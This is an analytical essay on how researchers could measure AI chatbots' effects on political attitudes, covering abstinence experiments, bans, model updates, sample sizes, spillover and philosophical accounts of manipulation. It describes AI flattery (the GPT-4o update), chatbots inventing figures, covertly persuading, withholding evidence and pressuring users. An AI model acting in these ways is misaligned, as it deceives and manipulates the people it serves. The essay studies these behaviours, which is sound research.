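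For the many people who already use AI, the opposite design, taking AI away, is more informative. Zhao and colleagues paid 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked ChatGPT accounts for new messages. Of the two-week participants who finished the study, 81% complied fully.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and people saw others in person more often. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the study, when participants could use AI freely again. The effect was larger among people who had held an account longer, but it did not depend on daily time spent with AI. A panel should therefore record when people started using AI as well as how much they use it now.

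The main weakness is that more of the two-week group completed the final survey (86%, compared with 74% of the one-day group). The two-week group had more money at stake, which may have kept some unenthusiastic people in the study.

If researchers used this design to study political attitudes, the extra social contact would make the results harder to interpret. People who give up AI lose its arguments, its repetition and their bond with it, and they also talk more with friends and colleagues, who have their own opinions. Any of these changes could shift their attitudes. Blocking AI therefore measures the overall effect of AI use, but researchers need a chatbot they can alter to separate the mechanisms.

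Velez and colleagues supplied such a chatbot. Instructing the chatbot to argue about basic income raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. The effect on people who had such a conversation because of their assignment was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is about a fifth of the effect of the single open conversation.

Before the main experiment, the researchers had also paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which praised social media to some and gave others a balanced view. These conversations moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. Brief mentions in unrelated conversations seem to do much less than a conversation about the issue itself, even with an assistant people already know. But the chatbot always combined reasons with exposure, so neither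 result shows which mattered.

Encouragement experiments can measure behavior as well as survey answers. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 American elections, planned to match willing participants to official voting records, have them divide $100 among ten nonprofits, and pay them $5 for their video watch histories. An AI panel could use the same measures, with chat histories in place of watch histories.

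### Use bans, outages and model updates

Sometimes a government or a company changes people's access to AI for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Researchers can then compare how attitudes change among the people affected with how they change among similar people who are not. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups' attitudes would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

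Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an early study of the ban, examined productivity and noted that nobody had reliable data on how many Italians used ChatGPT. If few people use a chatbot, even a large effect on them can be undetectable in a national average.

*Beyond Code* (2025), which used the same ban to study software development, describes another source of dilution. Some Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. If 30% of users did so and the ban lowered an outcome by 10 points among the rest, the average fall among all users would be 7 points. Both studies measured work rather than attitudes.

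Outages affect people more suddenly, but only for hours. Singapore Management University describes a study in which stock trading volume fell roughly 10% during ChatGPT outages. The researchers checked the news to make sure other services hadn't failed at the same times. Outages are useful for studying trading because investors act within minutes. An opinion formed over months will not disappear during an afternoon without ChatGPT, so outages can test only very short-lived influence.

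Bans and outages also remove everything at once. A model update is more promising, because the same people keep using the same product while its answers change. A study could work as follows:

1. Put the same questions to the chatbot every week, to find out what changed and when.
2. Define the affected group as everyone who used the chatbot before the update, including those who later quit.
3. Compare their change in attitude with that of people who use other chatbots.
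4. Repeat the comparison for an issue on which the chatbot's answers stayed the same.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found an update that could have served this purpose. In February 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok 3 tailored its answers about abortion to the user's politics. Its answers to strongly liberal users averaged 9.2 on a scale where 0 is the most anti-abortion position and 5 is neutral. In July, Grok 4.3's answers to liberal users averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 over three rounds of questions, although it still accommodated conservatives.

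Liberal Grok users would be the affected group, and liberal users of other chatbots the comparison group. If Grok had influenced its users, support for abortion rights should have fallen in the first group relative to the second. But the audit measured answers, not users' opinions, and it ran tests only in February and July, so it can't show when the change happened. Grok also became more willing to answer conservatives, so both what it said and whom it answered changed. Even weekly tests could miss such a change if researchers looked only at the average position and counted refusals as neutral.

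Researchers can identify a mechanism from an update only if the update changes just one ingredient. The closest example is probably the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. OpenAI reversed it after a week, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). By surveying a panel every few days, researchers could have compared opinions before, during and after that week. However, a bond with a chatbot takes longer than a week to form, and many users found the flattery off-putting.

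GPT-5, which followed in August 2025, was a larger change. Users complained that it had lost the warmth and rapport of GPT-4o, but OpenAI promoted it as better at programming and less likely to make things up. If its users' opinions had changed, either its manner or its accuracy could have caused it. Some of the most attached users may also have left, so the affected group has to include people who quit.

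Several studies have used Reddit posts to look at model updates and releases. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) found that after the release of GPT-5, posts about creative projects in AI-companion communities fell sharply and posts about changes to the model rose. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compared posts before and after several releases. Comparing only the days around a release leaves less time for other events to interfere, but a common difficulty is that such short windows can contain few posts. In this study, the shortest window before the release of DeepSeek R1 contained just 24.

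The largest of these studies, *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), covers 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors in Reddit's main forum for American politics. After the release of ChatGPT, liberal authors' comments became slightly more liberal, conservative authors' comments slightly more conservative, and hostility fell. But ChatGPT may have written some of the comments, in which case its writing accounts for part of the shift, and the authors' own views may not have changed.

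### How many people a study needs

Population studies need large samples because most people never have the relevant conversation, and part of its effect fades before the survey. Suppose a conversation raises support for the congestion charge by 10 points in the laboratory. If 20% of people with access to the chatbot have such a conversation, and 40% of the effect persists until the survey, the average effect of access is

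10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 points.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a comparison of two randomly assigned groups needs about this many people in each:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (effect)²

With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting an effect of 0.8 points requires about 15,300 people per group. A mechanism responsible for a quarter of that effect contributes 0.2 points. Detecting it takes 16 times as many people, or about 245,000 per group, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A comparison between two equal halves of Pew's 5,119 respondents could reliably detect only differences of about 2 points or more.

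These inputs may also be too optimistic. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, covert persuasion moved people about 19% as far as the open conversation did. That figure already includes fading, so it would replace the 40%. The average effect would then be 0.38 points, and detecting it would take about 68,000 people per group.

Embedding an experiment in a panel makes the task much easier, first because the panel already has records of people's earlier attitudes. Someone who opposed the charge in six earlier surveys will probably oppose it in the seventh, and accounting for this removes much of the variation between people. Velez and colleagues had up to six earlier measures of each person's attitude. Their standard error was 0.018 standard deviations, whereas a simple comparison of the same 2,566 people would have given about 0.04. The adjustment improved precision roughly as much as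 a sample four or five times larger would have.

The second reason is that researchers can increase exposure. The table assumes that earlier answers and background data explain 80% of the variation in attitudes, except in the first row, where researchers have only one survey.

| Design | People per group to detect the whole effect | To detect a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| Access or no access to the chatbot, one survey | 15,300 | 245,000 |
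| The same, with earlier answers | 3,100 | 49,000 |
| Encouragement that raises exposure from 20% to 60% | 770 | 12,300 |
| The panel's own chatbot, which reaches 60% of its users | 340 | 5,500 |

In the third row, the groups differ by 40 percentage points in exposure, so the effect is 10 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.6 points. In the last row, the researchers decide what the chatbot says. If they remove one ingredient for half of its users, the difference applies to all of the 60% who discuss the charge. An ingredient that produces a quarter of the laboratory effect contributes 2.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6 points, and 5,500 people per group are enough to detect it.

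Such a study would be feasible, but it would no longer describe ordinary use by ordinary people. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in three states. About 7,100 started the first survey, and 3,160 took part in the experiment. Democrats made up 51% of these participants, compared with 39% of registered voters in those states. Participants earned $4 for each week of the treatment period in which they had at least ten conversations. Researchers could use an embedded experiment to estimate the effect of each ingredient, and a representative panel to estimate how often people encounter it.

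### Spillover between users

All these calculations assume that one person's conversation with an AI doesn't affect anyone else. But people pass on what they hear, so a woman whose chatbot gave her traffic figures may repeat them to her husband in the control group.

This can distort the results in two ways. If such talk adds 0.2 points to support in both groups, the groups still differ by 0.8 points, although the chatbot has raised support by 1 point among people with access. If the talk mainly reaches the control group, perhaps because the researchers put partners in different groups, the difference shrinks to 0.6 points. Detecting it with a single survey then takes about 27,300 people per group instead of 15,300. Assigning whole households to the same group avoids some of this distortion.

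People can also read an AI's answers without using the AI themselves. On X, users can ask Grok a question in a public discussion, and it replies there. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 169,137 such questions and their replies. Most of the questions asked for context or tried to verify something, and about 77% of the users in the study asked only once. Someone who never asks Grok anything may still read many of these replies, but a survey would count that person as a non-user.

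Spillover also makes it harder to identify the mechanism. Suppose a chatbot persuades 20 of a town's 100 residents with good traffic figures. Five others then decide to support the charge because they notice that more of their neighbors do. Social proof moved those five, since nobody gave them a reason. But if the chatbot's reasons had been poor and had persuaded nobody, the five would not have changed their minds either. If we apply the counterfactual definition to the whole town, all 25 changes are argument-driven. If we apply it to what each person heard, only 20 are. Researchers need to say which count they are estimating, because an experiment on isolated individuals would find only the first 20.

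To measure spillover, researchers can randomize in two stages:

1. Randomly choose towns in which either 60% or 10% of panel members will receive encouragement to use the chatbot.
2. Within each town, randomly choose which members receive it.
3. Compare members without encouragement in the two kinds of town. A difference between them is spillover.

Asking these members how many neighbors support the charge and which reasons they have heard would suggest how the influence reached them. A stronger test would have the chatbot use good reasons in some towns and poor ones in others. If the attitudes of members without encouragement change equally in both groups of towns, the quality of the AI's reasons did not affect the change that spread to them.

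Comparing towns takes more people than comparing individuals, because residents of the same town tend to have similar opinions. If each town has 100 panel members and 2% of the variation in attitudes is between towns, the sample has to be about three times as large (1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98).

Online conversation also crosses town lines, since people everywhere can read a reply that Grok posts on X. A national ban would cut off more of this kind of spillover, because people could no longer get new answers to pass on to their neighbors. But a ban in one country gives researchers only one affected country to compare with the rest.

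## Judge whether the influence was legitimate

Suppose the woman's support for the congestion charge rose by ten points, and researchers establish that seven came from the chatbot's reasons and three from repetition. They have explained why she changed her mind, but not whether the chatbot influenced her fairly. Many philosophers and AI researchers would accept the seven points and worry about the three. That is a sensible starting point, but a chatbot can also use reasons unfairly or repeat things for legitimate purposes.

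### Why reasons get the benefit of the doubt

On the usual view, giving someone reasons leaves the decision to their own judgment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly defines rational persuasion as persuasion that succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny.

The idea draws heavily on Immanuel Kant, who held that we must not treat people as mere objects. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), says a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers."

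El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) apply the distinction to AI in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They define rationally persuasive output as output that gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's decision-making. They regard that damage as a process harm, which occurs even if the person ends up better off. Rational persuasion causes no process harm, but its outcome can still be bad. For example, good arguments might persuade someone to cook a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to.

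This resembles the distinction between argument-driven and exposure-driven change, but El-Sayed and colleagues classify what the AI does, whereas the counterfactual definition depends on why the listener's attitude changed. A chatbot can offer sound evidence to someone who agrees only because she likes the chatbot.

Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation is. Most of their accounts fall into three groups, and each has trouble with some cases.

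| Manipulation as | How it could happen with a chatbot | What the account has trouble with |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Repetition makes a claim feel true without the user noticing | Nagging and peer pressure, which people usually notice |
| Trickery | The chatbot invents a majority in favor of the charge | Nagging and peer pressure, which need not involve any falsehood |
| Pressure | An AI companion turns cold when its user disagrees | Deception that puts no pressure on anyone |

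Non-rational influence can also be harmless. A smoker may learn nothing new from shocking pictures of what smoking does to people, but the pictures aren't obviously manipulative, and neither is dressing well for an interview. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the line between harmful manipulation and legitimate influence as contentious.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is hard to maintain in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise and also shames a client about their body. An experiment that varies the evidence and the shaming separately could at least show how much each contributed.

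### The case for optimism

In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford calls the British and election experiments good news. In his view, the models persuaded people the way people persuade each other, with evidence and arguments. He concludes that no magic words make people believe whatever a machine tells them. He expects that if persuasion depends on facts, the side whose case best fits the truth will have an advantage in the long run.

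Stafford also considers a pessimistic alternative, in which campaigns invent facts, or corrupt the institutions that establish them, until facts lose their value. He thinks this danger is limited because people who hear one side will usually hear the other too, and because they will stop trusting models that keep misleading them. He points out that people have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years, and books still inform us.

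Stafford's optimism about the method of persuasion seems partly justified, since removing facts and reasoning eliminated much of the effect. But the experiments didn't show that people respond specifically to good evidence, and accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Stafford likens this to the philosophical concept of bullshit, which means choosing what to say by how it sounds, whether or not it is true.

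His remedy also depends on people discovering the errors. A woman who accepts a false traffic figure may never learn that it was false, in which case she has no reason to trust the chatbot less. Distrust also has a downside. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that people who grow stubborn against AI persuasion may fail to take important new ideas seriously.

### How arguments can wrong people

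If a chatbot invents its traffic figures and the woman reasons carefully from them, the change is argument-driven but clearly not legitimate. The lie works because she responds to evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Massimo Renzo thinks manipulation generally works this way, by turning people's ability to respond to reasons against them.

True claims can mislead as well. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would count against her pro-choice position. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and therefore doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, and it has five conditions:

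1. Anna is trying to persuade Bob.
2. She sincerely believes that her conclusion is true and justified.
3. She knows of accurate information that he might count as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately withholds this information so that it won't mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to do this.

Breakey argues that Anna wrongs Bob because he never agreed to hear an edited case and she decides for him what he may weigh. The fifth condition exempts open advocates such as salespeople and politicians, whose listeners know to look elsewhere for the other side. A chatbot that a campaign clearly labels as its own could therefore argue one side, but an assistant that people take to be neutral could not. Breakey accepts that lack of time can excuse an omission in a short exchange, but not in long or repeated discussions, and many people talk to the same chatbot every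 day.

A chatbot may not sincerely believe or deliberately withhold anything, so these conditions may not literally apply to it. One response is that systems without intentions cannot manipulate. Another, from the philosopher Michael Klenk, is to define manipulation as influencing people without regard for whether the method reveals reasons to them. Klenk's definition seems to fit the models in the British experiments that used whichever reply a second model predicted would be most persuasive.

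To judge legitimacy, we should ask both what moved the listener and whether the source would have argued differently given different evidence. Researchers can test the second more easily with a chatbot than with a person. They could give one copy studies in which congestion charges work and another copy studies in which they fail, then ask both for advice. If both recommend the charge with equal confidence, the chatbot isn't following the evidence, even if its users are following it carefully. An open advocate would fail this test too, so the result matters most for assistants that people treat as neutral.

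Even an honest chatbot can cause a problem if everyone gets their arguments from it. Suppose any source of advice has a 30% chance of missing an important objection to the charge. If 101 residents of a town each consult a different, independent source, the chance that most of them miss the objection is below 1 in 10,000. If they all rely on one chatbot that gives everyone the same arguments, the chance is 30%. The town loses the protection that comes from people making different mistakes, even if each resident weighs the arguments well.

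### When familiarity is a good guide

People who believe familiar claims aren't necessarily being foolish. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that using ease of processing as a sign of truth is justified if most of the statements a person encounters are true. In their example, 90% of the familiar statements are true, and people judge 60% of familiar statements to be true regardless of which ones are. The share of correct judgments is then

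0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58,

which is better than the 50% they would get by guessing. The result stays above 50% as long as more than half of the statements are true. Even the March 2025 version of GPT-4o with the information prompt, at 62% accurate claims, would pass with about 52%.

This argument doesn't justify relying on familiarity in particular, because it assumes that true and false statements become familiar equally easily. If they do, familiarity carries no information about whether a statement is true. In the example, 90% of familiar statements are true only because 90% of all the statements are, and someone who believed every statement would be right 90% of the time, more often than someone who believed only the familiar ones. Relying on familiarity is justified only if a true claim tends to come up more often than a false one.

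Reber and Unkelbach give a reason to expect this. There is one true figure for the Great Pyramid's height and countless false ones, so the true figure should come up more often than any particular false one. That is plausible when many people are separately trying to get the figure right, but it fails when a single system produces the repetition. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, 70 of them true, but repeats only 30% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones because the false ones suit its case. Then 21 true claims and 27 false ones become familiar, so a familiar claim has only a 44% chance of being true.

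Reber and Unkelbach recognize marketing and political campaigns as exceptions for a similar reason. A popular chatbot could repeat the same mistake in millions of conversations without any campaign. Their argument is also weaker for opinions, such as the view that a congestion charge is fair, because there may be no external fact to check them against.

People can learn to stop trusting the cue. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which participants saw statements they knew to be true or false, and the easy-to-read ones were always false. Afterwards, they judged repeated statements less likely to be true than new ones. But participants had feedback about which statements were false during this training, and chatbot users rarely get that. A simple warning may not be enough, since Hassan and Barber cite research in which repetition increased belief even when people knew the source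 was unreliable.

### When agreement and trust are good guides

Agreement is often better evidence than familiarity, provided the people or systems that agree reached their views independently. Relying on agreement is therefore reasonable if people can tell independent advisers from copies of one adviser, but they often seem unable to.

In *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, Pillai and Fazio report three experiments in which 718 Americans read news headlines several times. Repetition raised belief by similar amounts whether one social media user shared a headline repeatedly or several users shared it. Ignoring the number of users may be sensible when the wording is identical, because they could all have copied the same article. But the result was the same when different users shared differently worded versions from different news outlets.

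In four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus*, people were as confident in a conclusion that came from one primary source as in one that came from several independent sources. This happened even when they had just said that independent sources were more believable. However, Pillai and Fazio cite research in which people gave independent sources more weight, so people don't always make this mistake. Whether they do may depend on how easily they can see where each claim came from.

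These results are a reason to worry about many chatbots repeating one source, but they are not a reason to reject every appeal to a majority. El-Sayed and colleagues list statements about what most people do as a possible form of social conformity pressure, which they class as manipulative. That seems too broad, because an accurate poll of people who live with a congestion charge is evidence about whether the charge is tolerable.

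Trusting a source can also be reasonable if it has a good record on the subject. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) warns that a doctor who abandons their own reasoning for an AI's unexplained verdict no longer has any reasons for the diagnosis. It also warns that an AI's strong record may make it seem infallible, while a human expert's mistakes are easier to detect. Attachment is harder to defend than trust based on a good record, because months of pleasant personal conversation are little evidence that a companion is right about traffic.

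### A culture that drifts without deception

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as they hand more work and decisions to AI, without any AI plotting to take power. This could happen even if AI always treated each person fairly.

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, habits and values as cultural variants that compete to spread. Until now, every variant has needed people to carry it. Useful ideas often spread because they helped the communities that held them, and an idea could only become so harmful, because a community it ruined could no longer pass it on. The researchers expect this protection to weaken once AI systems create, select and transmit much of culture. An idea could then spread because AI systems process it easily, whether or not it is good for people. Culture could also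 change too fast for societies to learn which ideas are dangerous.

Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behavior in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm was small, so the example shows that such a pattern can spread through AI systems but not that it can damage a culture.

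In the milder outcome they describe, art and ideas made for people flourish, but people have much less say in how culture develops. This could happen without deception, even if every recommendation suited its user and every argument were sound. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, likewise treats manipulation as only a possible part of the cultural mechanism in its summary.

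No finding about individual persuasion could settle whether AI will change which questions a culture asks. Even if a perfect experiment showed that AI changes opinions only through accurate, well-balanced arguments, people could still judge only the arguments they encounter. If every chatbot discussed streets mainly in terms of traffic speed, people might stop asking whether children can play there. Comparing the experiment's groups would not reveal this change, because the control group would live in the same culture and share the same blind spot.

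Finding that all the change was exposure-driven wouldn't settle whether the influence was legitimate either. Different AI systems might push people in different directions, so that the effects cancel out, or they might push people toward ideas that are good for them.

It is also hard to say what would count as drift, because culture shapes the preferences that people use to judge it. People could sincerely approve of values that their grandparents would have found appalling, and sometimes they would be right. Kulveit and colleagues reply that we can still study how cultural patterns affect people's welfare. Such study helps identify clear harms such as illness or isolation, but is less useful for settling disputes about what a good life is.

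Persuasion experiments bear on one step of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues count critical discussion among the ways people deliberately guide their culture. That safeguard would look weak if people accepted poor reasons as readily as good ones, and stronger if good reasons persuaded them much more, at least for the ideas that people discuss.

### Four provisional verdicts

In each of these invented cases, the woman's support for the congestion charge rises ten points after she talks to an AI she believes is neutral.

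| Kind of change | What happened | Verdict | What we still need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument-driven, accurate | The chatbot gave correct figures from ten cities, and weaker evidence would have moved her much less | Legitimate | Did it leave out evidence that she would have counted against the charge, such as new metro lines in those cities? |
| Argument-driven, inaccurate | The chatbot gave false figures, and she reasoned well from them | Illegitimate | Where did the figures come from? If a reputable report contained the error, this was an honest mistake that needs correcting |
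| Exposure-driven, accurate | The chatbot correctly reported that most residents of cities with a charge support it, and she followed the majority | Acceptable | Would it have mentioned the poll if the result had gone the other way? |
| Exposure-driven, inaccurate | Her AI companion often said that charges have ended congestion everywhere, and she came to believe it through familiarity and fondness | Illegitimate | Did its developers train it to promote the claim, or did it pick up a common misconception? The answer affects who is to blame |

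The first verdict could have been different if the chatbot had left out the metro lines. That omission would be easier to excuse if the chatbot had introduced itself as the campaign's advocate, because she would have known to look for the other side. That introduction would not excuse made-up figures, since even an open advocate shouldn't lie.
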